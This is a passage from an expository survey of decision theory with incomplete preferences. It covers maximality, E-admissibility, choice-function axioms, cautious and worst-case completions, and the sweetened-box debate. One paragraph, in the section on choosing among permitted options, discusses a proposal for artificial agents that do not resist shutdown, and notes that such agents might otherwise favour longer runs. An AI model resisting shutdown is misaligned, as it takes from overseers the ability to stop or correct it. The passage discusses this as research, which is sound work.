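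The reason is geometric. If x is a maximal option, nothing on the menu lies in the region of options that would beat x under every function. The menu and this region are both convex, so a line (or a hyperplane in higher dimensions) can separate them. Its slope gives the weights under which x is best. A menu of three separate points is not convex, so there may be no such line. Neither A nor B lies above and to the right of C, but any line through C that keeps the region above and to the right of C on one side also has A or B on that side.

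Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. Four of the bets are maximal, and three of those are E-admissible. The fourth pays 2.35 whatever happens. Of the other bets, one pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the first of these with a probability of 20 per cent and the second otherwise gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than 2.35.

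### Maximising without optimising

A finite menu always has a maximal option. A search that starts at any option and keeps moving to a strictly better one can never return to an earlier option, because strict preference is transitive, so it must end at a maximal one. On an infinite menu the search may go on forever, as it does among all sums of money below one dollar. Troffaes proves that a preorder has a maximal option on every compact menu if, for each option, the options at least as good as it form a closed set. Every option on the menu then has a maximal option at least as good as it. By contrast, even a menu of two options may have no optimal option.

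Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to take one over the other. If the donkey's preferences have a gap between the haystacks, neither haystack is optimal. But both are maximal and starving is not, so a donkey that chooses a maximal option will eat.

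Sen also notes that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about and who makes it. A guest may be glad if the host offers them the most comfortable chair but reluctant to take it unasked. A theory of maximising can allow for this if it treats taking the chair and receiving it as different outcomes.

### Consistency between menus

The rules also differ in how the options they permit change from one menu to another. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* collects properties that capture these differences. The table below covers finite menus and assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy independence.

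| Condition | Optimal | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every menu has a permitted option | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding options never makes a forbidden option permitted (Sen's alpha) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing forbidden options never makes another forbidden option permitted (Aizerman's condition) | No | Yes | Yes |
| An option permitted on two menus is permitted on the combined menu (expansion) | Yes | Yes | No |
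| If a menu permits two options, any larger menu permits both or neither (Sen's beta) | Yes | No | No |
| If adding lotteries over the menu would make an option forbidden, it is already forbidden (mixing) | Yes | No | Yes |

All the counterexamples use the five prizes. Optimality permits nothing from the menu of A, B and C, but it permits B if we remove A and C. E-admissibility violates expansion because it permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. Maximality and E-admissibility both violate Sen's beta when we add the sweetening A⁺ to a menu of A and B. They permit both A and B before the addition, but only B of the two afterwards. This is reasonable for an agent with gaps, since A⁺ is better than A but not better than B. Maximality violates the mixing condition because it permits C until we add the lotteries between A and B.

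### Walley, Levi and pairwise comparison

Walley's rule, maximality, compares options in pairs. As Troffaes explains it, an agent strictly prefers one option to another if it would pay something to swap the second for the first, and maximality rules out an option only if the agent strictly prefers another. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he stresses that pairwise comparisons can't always determine what an agent may choose.

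The simplest argument for Levi's rule is that an agent can usually flip a coin. Evren imagines an academic booking a restaurant for a guest who may prefer meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both but not as well. If the third is mediocre enough, flipping a coin between the first two gives a higher expected utility whichever food the guest prefers, so there is no good reason to book the third.

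The original gaps remain after the coin flip, though. If the coin lands on A, the agent has to take A, which it still doesn't prefer to C. The argument works best for an agent that judges whole plans in advance and then carries them out.

Maximality also has the advantage of assuming less. *Lexicographic choice functions* describes it as the most conservative coherent rule that fits a given set of pairwise rankings. It forbids an option only when one of those rankings requires it. E-admissibility forbids some compromises that a cautious agent might want. Schervish and colleagues discuss a menu like A, B and C on which E-admissibility forbids only the option that a worst-case rule would choose.

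The disagreement depends partly on what a gap is. Suppose each weighting of the two scores is one way of making the word "better" precise. A or B is better than C under every weighting, so the menu definitely contains something better than C, though there is no answer as to which prize that is. Choosing C is then definitely a mistake. But if the prizes are incomparable or on a par, nothing on the menu is better than C, and it is much less clear why the agent shouldn't choose it.

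The threat of a sure loss doesn't decide between the two rules. Call a bet favourable if the agent must accept it when the only alternative is not betting. Schervish and colleagues show that under either rule, no finite collection of favourable bets can lose money in every state, because each bet has positive expected utility under every prior and so their sum does too. This result doesn't cover an agent who swaps A⁺ for B and then B for A, because those swaps are permitted but not required.

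### What pairwise comparisons miss

Schervish and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons lose information, sometimes even when the menu includes lotteries. In their example there are three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the agent can choose between three acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
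| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

The agent's priors are those with p₁ ≤ 1/3 and p₂ < 2p₁, plus those with p₂ = 2p₁ and p₁ > 0.2. This set is convex but neither open nor closed.

The act g is as good as f₁ only when p₂ equals 2p₁. Under all those priors p₁ is above 0.2, so f₂ is better than both, and g is not E-admissible. But g is maximal, even if the agent can also choose lotteries between the acts. The act f₁ is not better than g under every prior, because they sometimes tie. A lottery with any chance of f₂ is worse than g when p₁ is below 0.2 and p₂ is close enough to 2p₁.

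Adding the prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three acts are worth 0.2, makes g E-admissible but changes no strict preference between any two acts. So someone who knew all the agent's pairwise preferences couldn't tell whether the agent had this prior.

One point on the boundary of a set may seem too little to matter. A larger difference appears in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, who extend Levi's rule to sets of priors that need not be convex. Recall that an agent with only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 for rain has the same pairwise preferences as one with the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6. Offer both agents these three acts:

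- 0.45 for certain
- 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise
- about 0.82 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise

If the probability of rain is exactly 0.45, the bet on rain, the bet on dry weather and the certain 0.45 are all worth the same. At a higher probability the bet on rain is worth more than 0.45, and at a lower one the bet on dry weather is. The certain 0.45 is therefore among the best options only under the prior 0.45. If an agent may choose only options that are best under at least one of its priors, the agent with the whole range may choose the certain 0.45 but the agent with only two priors may not, whereas maximality permits it for both. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a menu of this kind for every prior over finitely many states, so an agent's permitted choices can reveal exactly which priors it has.

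These sets matter if an agent is sure that two events are independent. Suppose it thinks that two coins land independently, and that either both have a 20 per cent chance of heads or both have an 80 per cent chance. The average of these two priors gives each coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, but it gives a 34 per cent chance that both land heads, instead of the 25 per cent that independence requires. Under the average, information about one coin could therefore be worth paying for in a decision that concerns only the other. The agent can avoid this only if its set of priors leaves out the average.

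### Axioms for choice functions

If pairwise preferences leave out part of what guides an agent's choices, a theory can start from the choices themselves. A choice function gives the permitted options on each menu. Seidenfeld and colleagues adapt Anscombe and Aumann's axioms to choice functions:

- **Order.** Sen's alpha and a version of Aizerman's condition replace the complete ranking.
- **Independence and mixing.** Call one menu worse than another if no option from the first is permitted when the agent can choose from both. Mixing every option on both menus with the same lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which menu is worse. The mixing condition from the table must also hold.
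- **Continuity.** The comparisons between menus must behave consistently when the menus converge.
- **Dominance.** If we replace an option with one at least as good in every state, other forbidden options stay forbidden.

A choice function satisfies these axioms if it permits exactly the options that are best under at least one pair in a given set of probability–utility pairs. Conversely, every choice function that satisfies the axioms can be represented this way, but the utilities may be only almost state-independent, as in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's earlier theory of preferences. The mixing condition excludes maximality, so Van Camp, De Cooman and colleagues drop that condition from their version of the axioms in *Coherent Choice Functions, Desirability and Indifference*.

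In *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, De Bock and De Cooman (2019) give an interpretation that covers both E-admissibility and maximality. Their agent can judge that at least one gamble in a set is desirable without saying which. On the menu of A, B and C, swapping C for A changes the scores by (2, −1), and swapping C for B changes them by (−1, 2). An agent that follows E-admissibility judges that at least one of these swaps is an improvement. An agent that follows maximality because it has made no further judgements considers each swap separately, and neither is an improvement under every weighting.

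De Bock gives necessary and sufficient axioms for E-admissibility and for maximality by treating both as cases of a more general rule. The general rule can be described by sorting the agent's priors into groups, which may overlap. It permits an option if, for at least one group, no other option is better under every prior in the group. The rule is E-admissibility if each group contains only one prior, and maximality if a closed set of priors forms a single group. Other groupings can give rules that forbid more than maximality but less than E-admissibility.

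De Bock also distinguishes two meanings of "permitted". It may mean that the agent endorses an option, or only that the agent can't yet reject it. Maximality is easier to defend under the second meaning, since the agent may reject C later, after thinking about how to weigh the scores.

### Evren's scalarisation method

In Evren's representation, an agent prefers one option to another when every function in a compact set ranks it strictly higher. An option on a menu is E-admissible if it maximises some function in that set. If the set is convex, the E-admissible options are exactly those that would still be maximal if the agent could also choose any lottery over the menu.

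The result also gives economists a practical method called scalarisation. They maximise one function at a time and collect the solutions, instead of comparing every pair of options.

On menus that contain all mixtures of their options, the method finds exactly the maximal options for Evren's agents, but not for the five-prize agent. Suppose the scores on a menu fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The point (1, 0) is maximal because every other point has a lower first score, but any function that gives the second score some positive weight has its highest value elsewhere on the disc. The method therefore selects (1, 0) only if it includes u₁, which gives the second score no weight. But on a menu of lotteries between (4, 1) and (4, 0), every option maximizes u₁, although the agent prefers (4, 1) to all the rest. So the method misses a maximal option on the disc if it leaves u₁ out, and selects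 options that are not maximal on the second menu if it includes u₁.

An option this agent may choose can also stop being permitted in the limit. Suppose the agent can choose between (2, 1) and (2 + t, 0). Both are maximal when t is positive, but at t = 0 the second is worse. The cautious agent, who prefers only what is higher on both scores, may still take the second option at t = 0. Evren shows that for cautious agents, the limit of permitted choices from a converging sequence of menus is always permitted on the limiting menu.

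Scalarisation also applies to games. If every player has preferences of Evren's kind, a profile of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of some ordinary game in which each player has one utility function from their convex set. If we look only at pure strategies, the method gives the equilibria in which no player would prefer to randomise.

### Choosing among the permitted options

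Neither rule determines whether the agent should take A or B. Levi adds criteria for choosing among E-admissible options, including a security criterion. Evren describes a family of models with the same structure, in which the agent first finds the maximal options and then applies a secondary criterion.

The agent could pick at random, but then it matters which rule it used to narrow the options first. An equal-chance lottery over A, B and C scores about 2.33 on both functions. The agent would prefer one over only A and B, which scores 2.5 on both. Random picking can also make choices look intransitive, for example if the agent takes A over B one day and B over A⁺ the next, while always taking A⁺ over A.

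Elliott Thornley's 2024 proposal for artificial agents that don't resist shutdown needs an assumption about how agents choose when their preferences have gaps. The agents have preferences only between possible histories of the same length, but this alone would allow them to choose the longer history every time. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes how researchers separately train agents to randomise between the available lengths. Thorstad objects that this can sacrifice any amount of performance when a longer run would achieve more.

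An agent can also settle on a habit, such as always taking B over A. This breaks neither rule, and an observer who saw only these choices might conclude that the agent prefers B. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, the same agent instead keeps whichever of the two it starts with.

Other options on the menu may also affect which of two unranked options the agent chooses. Evren mentions a model by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella in which adding a third option that is worse than only one of the two makes the agent more likely to choose that one. Adding A to a menu of A⁺ and B could then lead the agent to choose A⁺ more often, because A⁺ is better than A and B is not. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both A⁺ and B with or without A on the menu, so they neither predict this effect nor rule it out.

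## Filling the gaps before choosing

Maximality and E-admissibility often permit several options and leave the agent to pick one. The agent can instead turn its incomplete preference into a complete one first, and then choose the best option. Maximising an Aumann utility does this, but the rankings it adds are arbitrary. Economists have therefore looked for axioms that determine how an agent fills the gaps.

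### From unanimity to the worst case

Gilboa and colleagues give their agent two preference relations. The first contains the rankings that the agent can justify to others, roughly as if it had proved each one from the evidence. The second contains the rankings that the agent acts on when it has to choose. It can't prove these, but nobody can convince it that they are wrong.

The justified relation satisfies Bewley's axioms, so it has a utility function u and a set of priors C, and it has gaps wherever the priors disagree. The choice relation is a complete and continuous preorder. Two axioms link them:

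- **Consistency.** If f is justifiably at least as good as g, the agent ranks f at least as high as g when it has to choose.
- **Default to certainty.** Let f be a constant act. If g is not justifiably at least as good as f, the agent strictly prefers f when it has to choose.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the agent must then rank acts by their worst expected utility. It ranks f at least as high as g exactly when

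min E_p[u(f)] ≥ min E_p[u(g)],

where each minimum is over the priors p in C. The set C and the function u are the same ones that represent the justified relation. This worst-case rule, known as maxmin expected utility, was already familiar from a 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, which derived it from axioms for a complete preference alone.

The proof looks for the constant act r that the agent finds exactly as good as g when it has to choose:

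1. The act g must be justifiably at least as good as r, because otherwise default to certainty would make r strictly better. So r's utility is no higher than g's expected utility under any prior.
2. Suppose r's utility were lower than g's worst expected utility. Then some better constant act would have a utility equal to that worst value, and g would be justifiably at least as good as this act. By consistency the agent would rank g above r, but the two are equally good.

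The value of g is therefore its worst expected utility. A weaker axiom, caution, requires only that f is at least as good as g when the agent can't justify g. The theorem still holds if the choice relation also satisfies monotonicity and if mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes their ranking.

In the rain bet example, the agent's probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.6. The bet is worth −0.9, the opposite bet −1.2, the bet plus 0.5 is worth −0.4, and not betting is worth 0. The agent could previously justify ranking only one of the six pairs of acts, the bet plus 0.5 over the original bet. It now ranks all six pairs and puts not betting first.

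### Less cautious completions

Consistency alone only restricts the bet's value to between −0.9 and 1.2, because the agent can justify ranking the bet above a sure loss of more than 0.9 and below a sure gain of more than 1.2. The default to certainty puts the value at the bottom of this range, but Gilboa and colleagues concede that this assumption is much more demanding than consistency. If the choice relation has to satisfy independence instead, the agent picks a single prior from C and maximises expected utility, but its evidence doesn't favour any particular prior.

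An agent could also default to uncertainty. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) completes a different incomplete preference in both ways, and calls the agent who reverses the caution axiom "reckless". With the same reversal, an agent with Bewley's preferences would value each act by its highest expected utility, and so would accept either the bet or its opposite.

In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) complete Bewley's preferences with a rule between these extremes. The agent gives weight α to an act's worst expected utility and 1 − α to its best. The bet is worth 1.2 − 2.1α and the opposite bet 0.9 − 2.1α. The agent refuses both if α is above 4/7, would accept either if α is below 3/7, and accepts only the bet if α is between the two values. The bet is always worth 0.3 more than its opposite, which agrees with the hope-and-prepare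 preference described earlier. Bardier and colleagues complete that preference with a rule of the same kind and show that the agent's choices determine α.

All these agents can justify exactly the same rankings. How they treat the bets depends on their attitude to uncertainty, which can't be inferred from the gaps in their preferences.

### A common unit for tastes

Completing a preference is harder when the gaps come from tastes than from beliefs. The worst-case rule can meaningfully compare one act's value under one prior with another act's value under a different prior because both values are on the same utility scale. Different utility functions have no common unit, so rescaling one can change which option has the highest minimum, as with the committee.

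Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, solve this problem for lotteries over money by measuring every lottery in money. The certainty equivalent c(p, v) is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery p according to the utility function v. The value of p is its lowest certainty equivalent over the set W of utility functions:

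V(p) = inf c(p, v), over all v in W.

Rescaling v doesn't change c(p, v). Adding the average of two functions in W to the set doesn't change the rule's result either, because if a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount under both functions, it is also at least as good under their average. The rule therefore avoids both problems with treating the set as a committee, which arise because the preference doesn't determine the members' scales or their number.

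Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule much the same way as the worst-case rule for priors. They start with an incomplete preference that satisfies independence and a closed-graph axiom, and that ranks larger sure amounts higher. They prove that it has exactly one cautious completion, meaning one that keeps all its weak rankings and favours a sure amount over a lottery whenever the original preference does not rank the lottery at least as high. This completion ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent across the utility functions that represent the incomplete preference.

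In one of their examples, the agent has two utility functions for x dollars, −exp(−0.0002x) and x to the power 0.8. The certainty equivalents, in dollars, are:

| Lottery | First function | Second function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80 per cent chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25 per cent chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20 per cent chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

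The functions disagree about both pairs of lotteries, so the incomplete preference ranks neither pair. The cautious agent takes the sure $3,000 from the first pair and the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 from the second. This violates independence, because each lottery in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of playing the corresponding lottery in the first. The pattern is a version of the Allais paradox, and more than half of the 95 people in a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky chose this way. Caution produces it because a sure amount has the same value under every function, while the agent values a risky lottery at the lowest value any function gives it.

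The pattern requires different functions to give the lowest value for different lotteries. For example, suppose an agent can't decide whether the utility of money is the amount itself or its square root. The square root always gives the lower value, so the agent behaves as if that were its only utility function.

*Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, extends the rule to bundles of money and other goods, still measuring their value in money. Suppose an agent can't decide whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. When it buys a mug, the worst case is that the mug is worth only $1, so it pays at most $1. When it sells one, the worst case is that the mug is worth $2, so it asks for at least $2. The rule thus predicts the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it.

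However, the choice of money as the unit matters. Offered either a mug or $1.50, this agent values the mug at $1 and takes the money. If it measured value in mugs, $1.50 would be worth either 1.5 mugs or 0.75 of a mug, so it would cautiously use the lower value and take the mug. Sure amounts are a natural standard of safety for gambles over money. But when both goods are certain, favouring the one used as the unit is a further assumption that has little to do with caution.

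### Confidence and stakes

Bewley's agent uses the same priors whether it is betting ten dollars or a million. Hill (2016) argues in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* that this is too rigid. Suppose fifteen balls are drawn from an urn with replacement and nine are black. One bet wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. A second bet multiplies both amounts by 100,000. Both bets are favourable if the probability of black is above 40 per cent. The draws support a probability above 40 per cent by a lenient statistical test but not by a strict one, so a person could reasonably prefer the small bet to not betting and leave the large bet unranked. Independence doesn't allow this if utility is proportional to money.

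Hill's agent has a nested family of sets of priors. The smallest set reflects all the agent's beliefs, including hunches, and the larger sets reflect only those held with more confidence. The stakes of a choice determine which set applies, and the agent ranks one act above another only if that ranking holds under every prior in the set. Hill allows various measures of stakes, such as the worst outcome either act could produce. As in Faro's model, an agent may accept one bet but not many copies of it, but here failures of transitivity only leave some pairs unranked and never produce cycles.

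An agent that has to choose can complete these preferences in two ways, both of which use a worst-case rule. It can respect its confidence, using the set of priors that corresponds to the stakes, or go on its hunches, using the smallest set whatever the stakes. Suppose the probability of black ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 in the smallest set and from 0.3 to 0.9 in the set for the large bet. An agent that goes on its hunches expects to gain at least $250,000 from the large bet, so it accepts. For an agent that respects its confidence, the worst case is an expected loss of $250,000, so it refuses. Hill compares the agent that goes on its hunches to an entrepreneur following a gut feeling, and the agent that respects its confidence to a governor deciding whether to permit a nuclear plant. If the smallest set contains a single prior, going on hunches is ordinary expected utility maximisation.

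Respecting confidence can make the completed preference cyclic. In Hill's example, utility equals money. The agent uses the single probability 0.6 for the first state if neither act can lose money, but every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 if one of them could lose 2,000.

| Act | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| f | 500 | 500 |
| g | 4,100 | −2,000 |
| h | 1,000 | 0 |

The stakes are high in the choice between f and g, and g's worst expected value is 440, so the agent takes f. The stakes are just as high between g and h, and h's worst expected value is 400, so the agent takes g. The stakes are low between f and h, and h is worth 600, so the agent takes h.

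The agent already had the last two preferences before the completion, because g beats h and h beats f under every prior that applies. Only f and g were unranked, and caution ranked f above g, which violates transitivity. Hill proves that in any transitive and continuous completion, the value of an act is a mixture of its lowest and highest expected utility over a set of priors that depends on the stakes of that act alone. In the example, this makes f worth 500 and h worth 600, so g must be worth at least 600. The expected value of g runs from 440 to 2,880, so the agent has to give at least 7 per cent of the weight to g's best case. An agent that follows its hunches avoids the problem because it judges every act by the same priors.

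### How the completed ranking behaves

The worst-case rule violates independence. In the example of the bet on rain, the agent prefers not betting to the bet. If we mix each option equally with the opposite bet, the bet and its opposite cancel out, leaving 0 in either state, while not betting becomes half of the opposite bet, with a worst value of −0.6. The agent now prefers the mixture that contains the bet. Gilboa and colleagues think that an agent needn't be embarrassed by this reversal, because mixing protects it against uncertainty in one case and not in the other. Mixing with a constant act gives no such protection in either case, and the rule still satisfies independence for those mixtures.

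A weaker property, convexity, does hold. If x is at least as good as y, then any mixture of the two is also at least as good as y. Cautious expected utility also has this property. *Revealed Convex Preference* gives a test of whether an agent's known rankings can be extended to some complete convex preference, without assuming a particular rule for filling the gaps.

If an agent had gaps in its preferences, these violations of independence can show where they were. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, note that for a wide class of complete preferences, the rankings that still hold after every mixture with a third act form a Bewley preference. If the agent filled its gaps with the worst-case rule, this is the preference it started with. If it filled them by choosing a single prior, every ranking still holds after mixing, so the gaps can't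 be recovered. Violations of independence also don't prove that the agent ever had gaps. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that in their own model, someone whose preferences were complete from the start could behave in exactly the same way.

In other respects the agent no longer acts as if it had gaps. It is indifferent between not betting and the bet plus 0.9, and any further improvement makes it prefer the bet. If it already holds the original bet, it gives the bet up, whereas Bewley's agent with inertia would keep it. It also can't move by permitted swaps from the bet plus 0.5 to not betting and then to the original bet, because it refuses the second swap.

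The completion can also lose information the agent had. The agent could justify a strict preference for the bet plus 0.9 over not betting. Under the worst-case rule, the agent is indifferent between the two and may then choose not to bet, although that option isn't maximal. Consistency allows this because it requires keeping only weak rankings, so the result is not a completion in the strict sense of keeping every ranking the agent had.

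Completing a preference can also conflict with respect for other people's indecision. Kurata and Nakamura consider the principle that a society should not rank one policy at least as high as another if none of its members does. When every member leaves two policies unranked, under this principle society must do the same, so its preference can't be complete. Society could instead combine the members' incomplete preferences first and complete the result only when it has to choose. The completed ranking then violates the principle, but the incomplete preference it was built from can still satisfy a version limited to policies whose outcomes everybody ranks the same way.

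## Choosing between lotteries when their outcomes are not ranked

An agent with gaps in its preferences can prefer one lottery to another without first filling any of those gaps. The agent with five prizes prefers an even chance of A or B to C, although it can't rank C against either of them. Strong independence implies many such preferences, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires, permits or forbids them.

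### Two opaque boxes

The debate began with a case in *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). In a version with the five prizes, a coin toss decides which of two opaque boxes gets A and which gets B. Someone sweetens the prize in the left box, which then holds either A⁺ or B⁺. The agent knows all this but can't see inside the boxes, and may take one.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A⁺ (4.5, 1.5) | B (1, 4) |
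| Tails | B⁺ (1.5, 4.5) | A (4, 1) |
| Expected scores | (3, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) |

The left box ranks above the right box under every weighting of the two scores. But however the coin landed, the prizes in the two boxes are unranked relative to each other, so an agent who could look inside would have no preference between the boxes.

Hare developed a theory for each verdict. Prospectism, which he cautiously prefers, resembles E-admissibility: an agent may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks A⁺ above A and B⁺ above B, so the agent must take the left box. Under deferentialism it may take either, as it could if it knew what the boxes held. Two principles lie behind these verdicts:

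- **Stochastic dominance.** If one lottery offers the same chances as another but of better prizes, the agent must prefer it.
- **Statewise maximality.** If there is no state in which the agent prefers what the first option gives to what the second gives, it need not prefer the first option.

Strong independence implies stochastic dominance. The right box gives an even chance of A or B. Replacing A with A⁺ improves this lottery, and then replacing B with B⁺ improves it again, which gives the left box. Any agent with a multi-utility representation therefore has to take the left box.

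Stochastic dominance needs a careful definition when some prizes are unranked. On the usual definition, one lottery dominates another only if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, explains a problem that Jeffrey Russell found with this test. Suppose one lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of (2, 2) and otherwise (0, 0), and another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first passes the test, although it has a 30 per cent chance of a prize worse than anything in the second. The corrected definition pairs equal portions of probability in the two lotteries so that every prize in the first is at least as good as its partner in the second, and at least one is better. The boxes meet this condition, with A⁺ paired with A and B⁺ with B.

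### Arguments for the sweetened box

Hare's simplest argument is that the sweetener is a reason to take the left box, and the agent knows of no reason to take the right one instead. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) reply that the sweetener is a reason only if other things are equal. The agent knows they aren't, because taking the sweetener means giving up a different prize.

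They use an example to show that counting reasons item by item can mislead. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for suits and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity also adds a suit to each box. However the coin lands, it adds a dollar to the right box. The recipient wants a suit together with casual clothes far more than any other combination, and only the left box can provide it. The recipient should therefore take the left box, although both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and the right box also has the dollar. Counting item by item fails here because a suit is worth more to someone who also gets casual clothes. In the five-prize example, the sweetener adds half a point to each score whichever prize it accompanies, so counting it separately does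 no harm.

Hare's other argument compares the two-box case with one in which a single box holds A or B, depending on a coin toss. The agent can take the single box with or without the sweetener, and obviously should take the sweetener. The chances of each prize are the same as in the two-box case, so if only the chances matter, the agent should take the left box there.

Bales and colleagues answer that the single box is an easy choice because the sweetener improves the prize in either state, whatever the odds. With two boxes, the odds matter. Suppose A goes in the left box only if a die shows six. The left box then has expected scores of (2, 4) and the right box (3.5, 1.5), so prospectism permits either. Bales and colleagues consider this a mismatch between the theory and the intuition behind it. However, the right box is much more likely to hold A at these odds, which gives anyone who cares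 mostly about the first score a good reason to take it. The odds also don't have to be exactly even for the left box to be required, contrary to what Bales and colleagues suggest. The five-prize agent must take the left box whenever the probability that it holds A is between 5/12 and 7/12.

Ralf Bader's 2018 argument for the left box appeals directly to stochastic dominance, a principle that even many theories that reject independence satisfy. The best reply for Bales and colleagues is that two choice situations can offer the same chances of each prize and still differ in a way that matters to an agent with incomplete preferences. The sweetened option may be certain to give a better prize than the alternative in one situation and certain not to in the other.

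Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer this reply with an argument that starts only from prizes the agent can rank. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if it doesn't care which prize it gets on heads and which on tails.

1. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect it cares about. This covers an apple and poison, and also poison and an orange.
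2. Now take three equally likely states and list the prizes in order. The agent is indifferent between (apple, orange, poison) and (poison, orange, apple), because only the apple and the poison change places. By similar swaps it is indifferent between the second of these and (orange, poison, apple), and between that and (orange, apple, poison).
3. The first and last gambles on this list both give poison in the third state. Ignoring that state, the agent must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, although it can't rank them.
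4. By the same reasoning it is coin-flip indifferent between A and B. Swapping them in the right box changes nothing that matters, and after the swap the left box has the better prize in both states.

The argument relies on transitivity and on the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles give the same prize. Some philosophers reject the sure-thing principle because of the Allais paradox. A defender of statewise maximality who keeps both assumptions has to deny the first step, and so has to care whether a fair coin gives the apple on heads and the poison on tails, or the reverse.

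### Arguments for taking either box

One argument for permission is that the agent may defer to its better-informed self, who would have no preference for the left box. Francis and Gustafsson object that this kind of deference gives the wrong answer in other cases. If one gamble gives A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse, the agent should be indifferent between them, even though it knows its informed self won't be. And if the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, not betting may be the only sensible choice, even though its informed self would prefer the winning bet.

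Miriam Schoenfield's 2014 argument, as Francis and Gustafsson present it, starts from the purpose of rules for choosing between gambles, which is to help us get better outcomes. The agent is certain that the left box won't give it a better outcome than the right one, so a rule that insists on the left box goes beyond that purpose. The argument seems to treat a state as neutral when there is a gap between the two prizes. If such states really were neutral, an option that is better in one state and in a gap in all the others should be better overall. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. The three states are equally likely:

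| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

G₁ has a better outcome than G₂ in the first state, and their outcomes in the other two states are not ranked. Likewise, G₂ is better than G₃ in the second state and G₃ is better than G₁ in the third, with the outcomes in the remaining states again unranked. Bader published a similar example, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that the printed version doesn't produce a cycle.

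They suggest that the considerations for and against a gamble's outcomes should also count for and against the gamble, even when they don't settle which outcome is better. On heads, switching from the right box to the left raises the first score by 3.5 and lowers the second by 2.5. On tails, it lowers the first by 2.5 and raises the second by 3.5. Neither change is an improvement, but on average they add half a point to each score. An agent that ignores this average gain cares about which prize is better overall but not about what makes the prizes good.

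Bales and colleagues defend statewise maximality, which they call Competitiveness, as a weak principle related to ordinary dominance reasoning. Competitiveness only permits options and never requires them, so the cycle doesn't refute it. They also find a stronger version attractive, which requires an agent to choose an option that is never worse than the alternative if the alternative is sometimes worse. The cycle does count against this stronger version.

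In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) raises a problem for the weaker version as well. Mira collects both items and is risk-neutral. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise for matchsticks, but she can't rank certain trades between the two. In one gamble, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The first is worth nothing on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But she may be unable to rank a loss of four matchsticks against a loss of two marbles, or a gain of four matchsticks against a gain of four marbles. Statewise maximality then lets her take the first gamble, even though each gamble involves only one kind of good and she can rank the outcomes within it.

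Ryan Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, thinks the usual dominance objection to prospectism is too hasty, but argues that the theory faces a worse one because it sometimes requires an option that can't turn out better than the alternative and may turn out worse. For example, if we add 0.1 to both scores of every prize in G₂ in the table, the improved gamble stochastically dominates G₁, so prospectism requires it. Yet its prize is worse than G₁'s in the first state and not ranked against it in the other two. With more grades of A, the required option can be worse in most states. Doody therefore proposes a Principle of Predominance, which permits the agent to refuse such options. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the reasons for permitting the agent to choose G₁ would also be reasons to prefer it, and that this preference would lead back to the cycle.

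### Negative dominance

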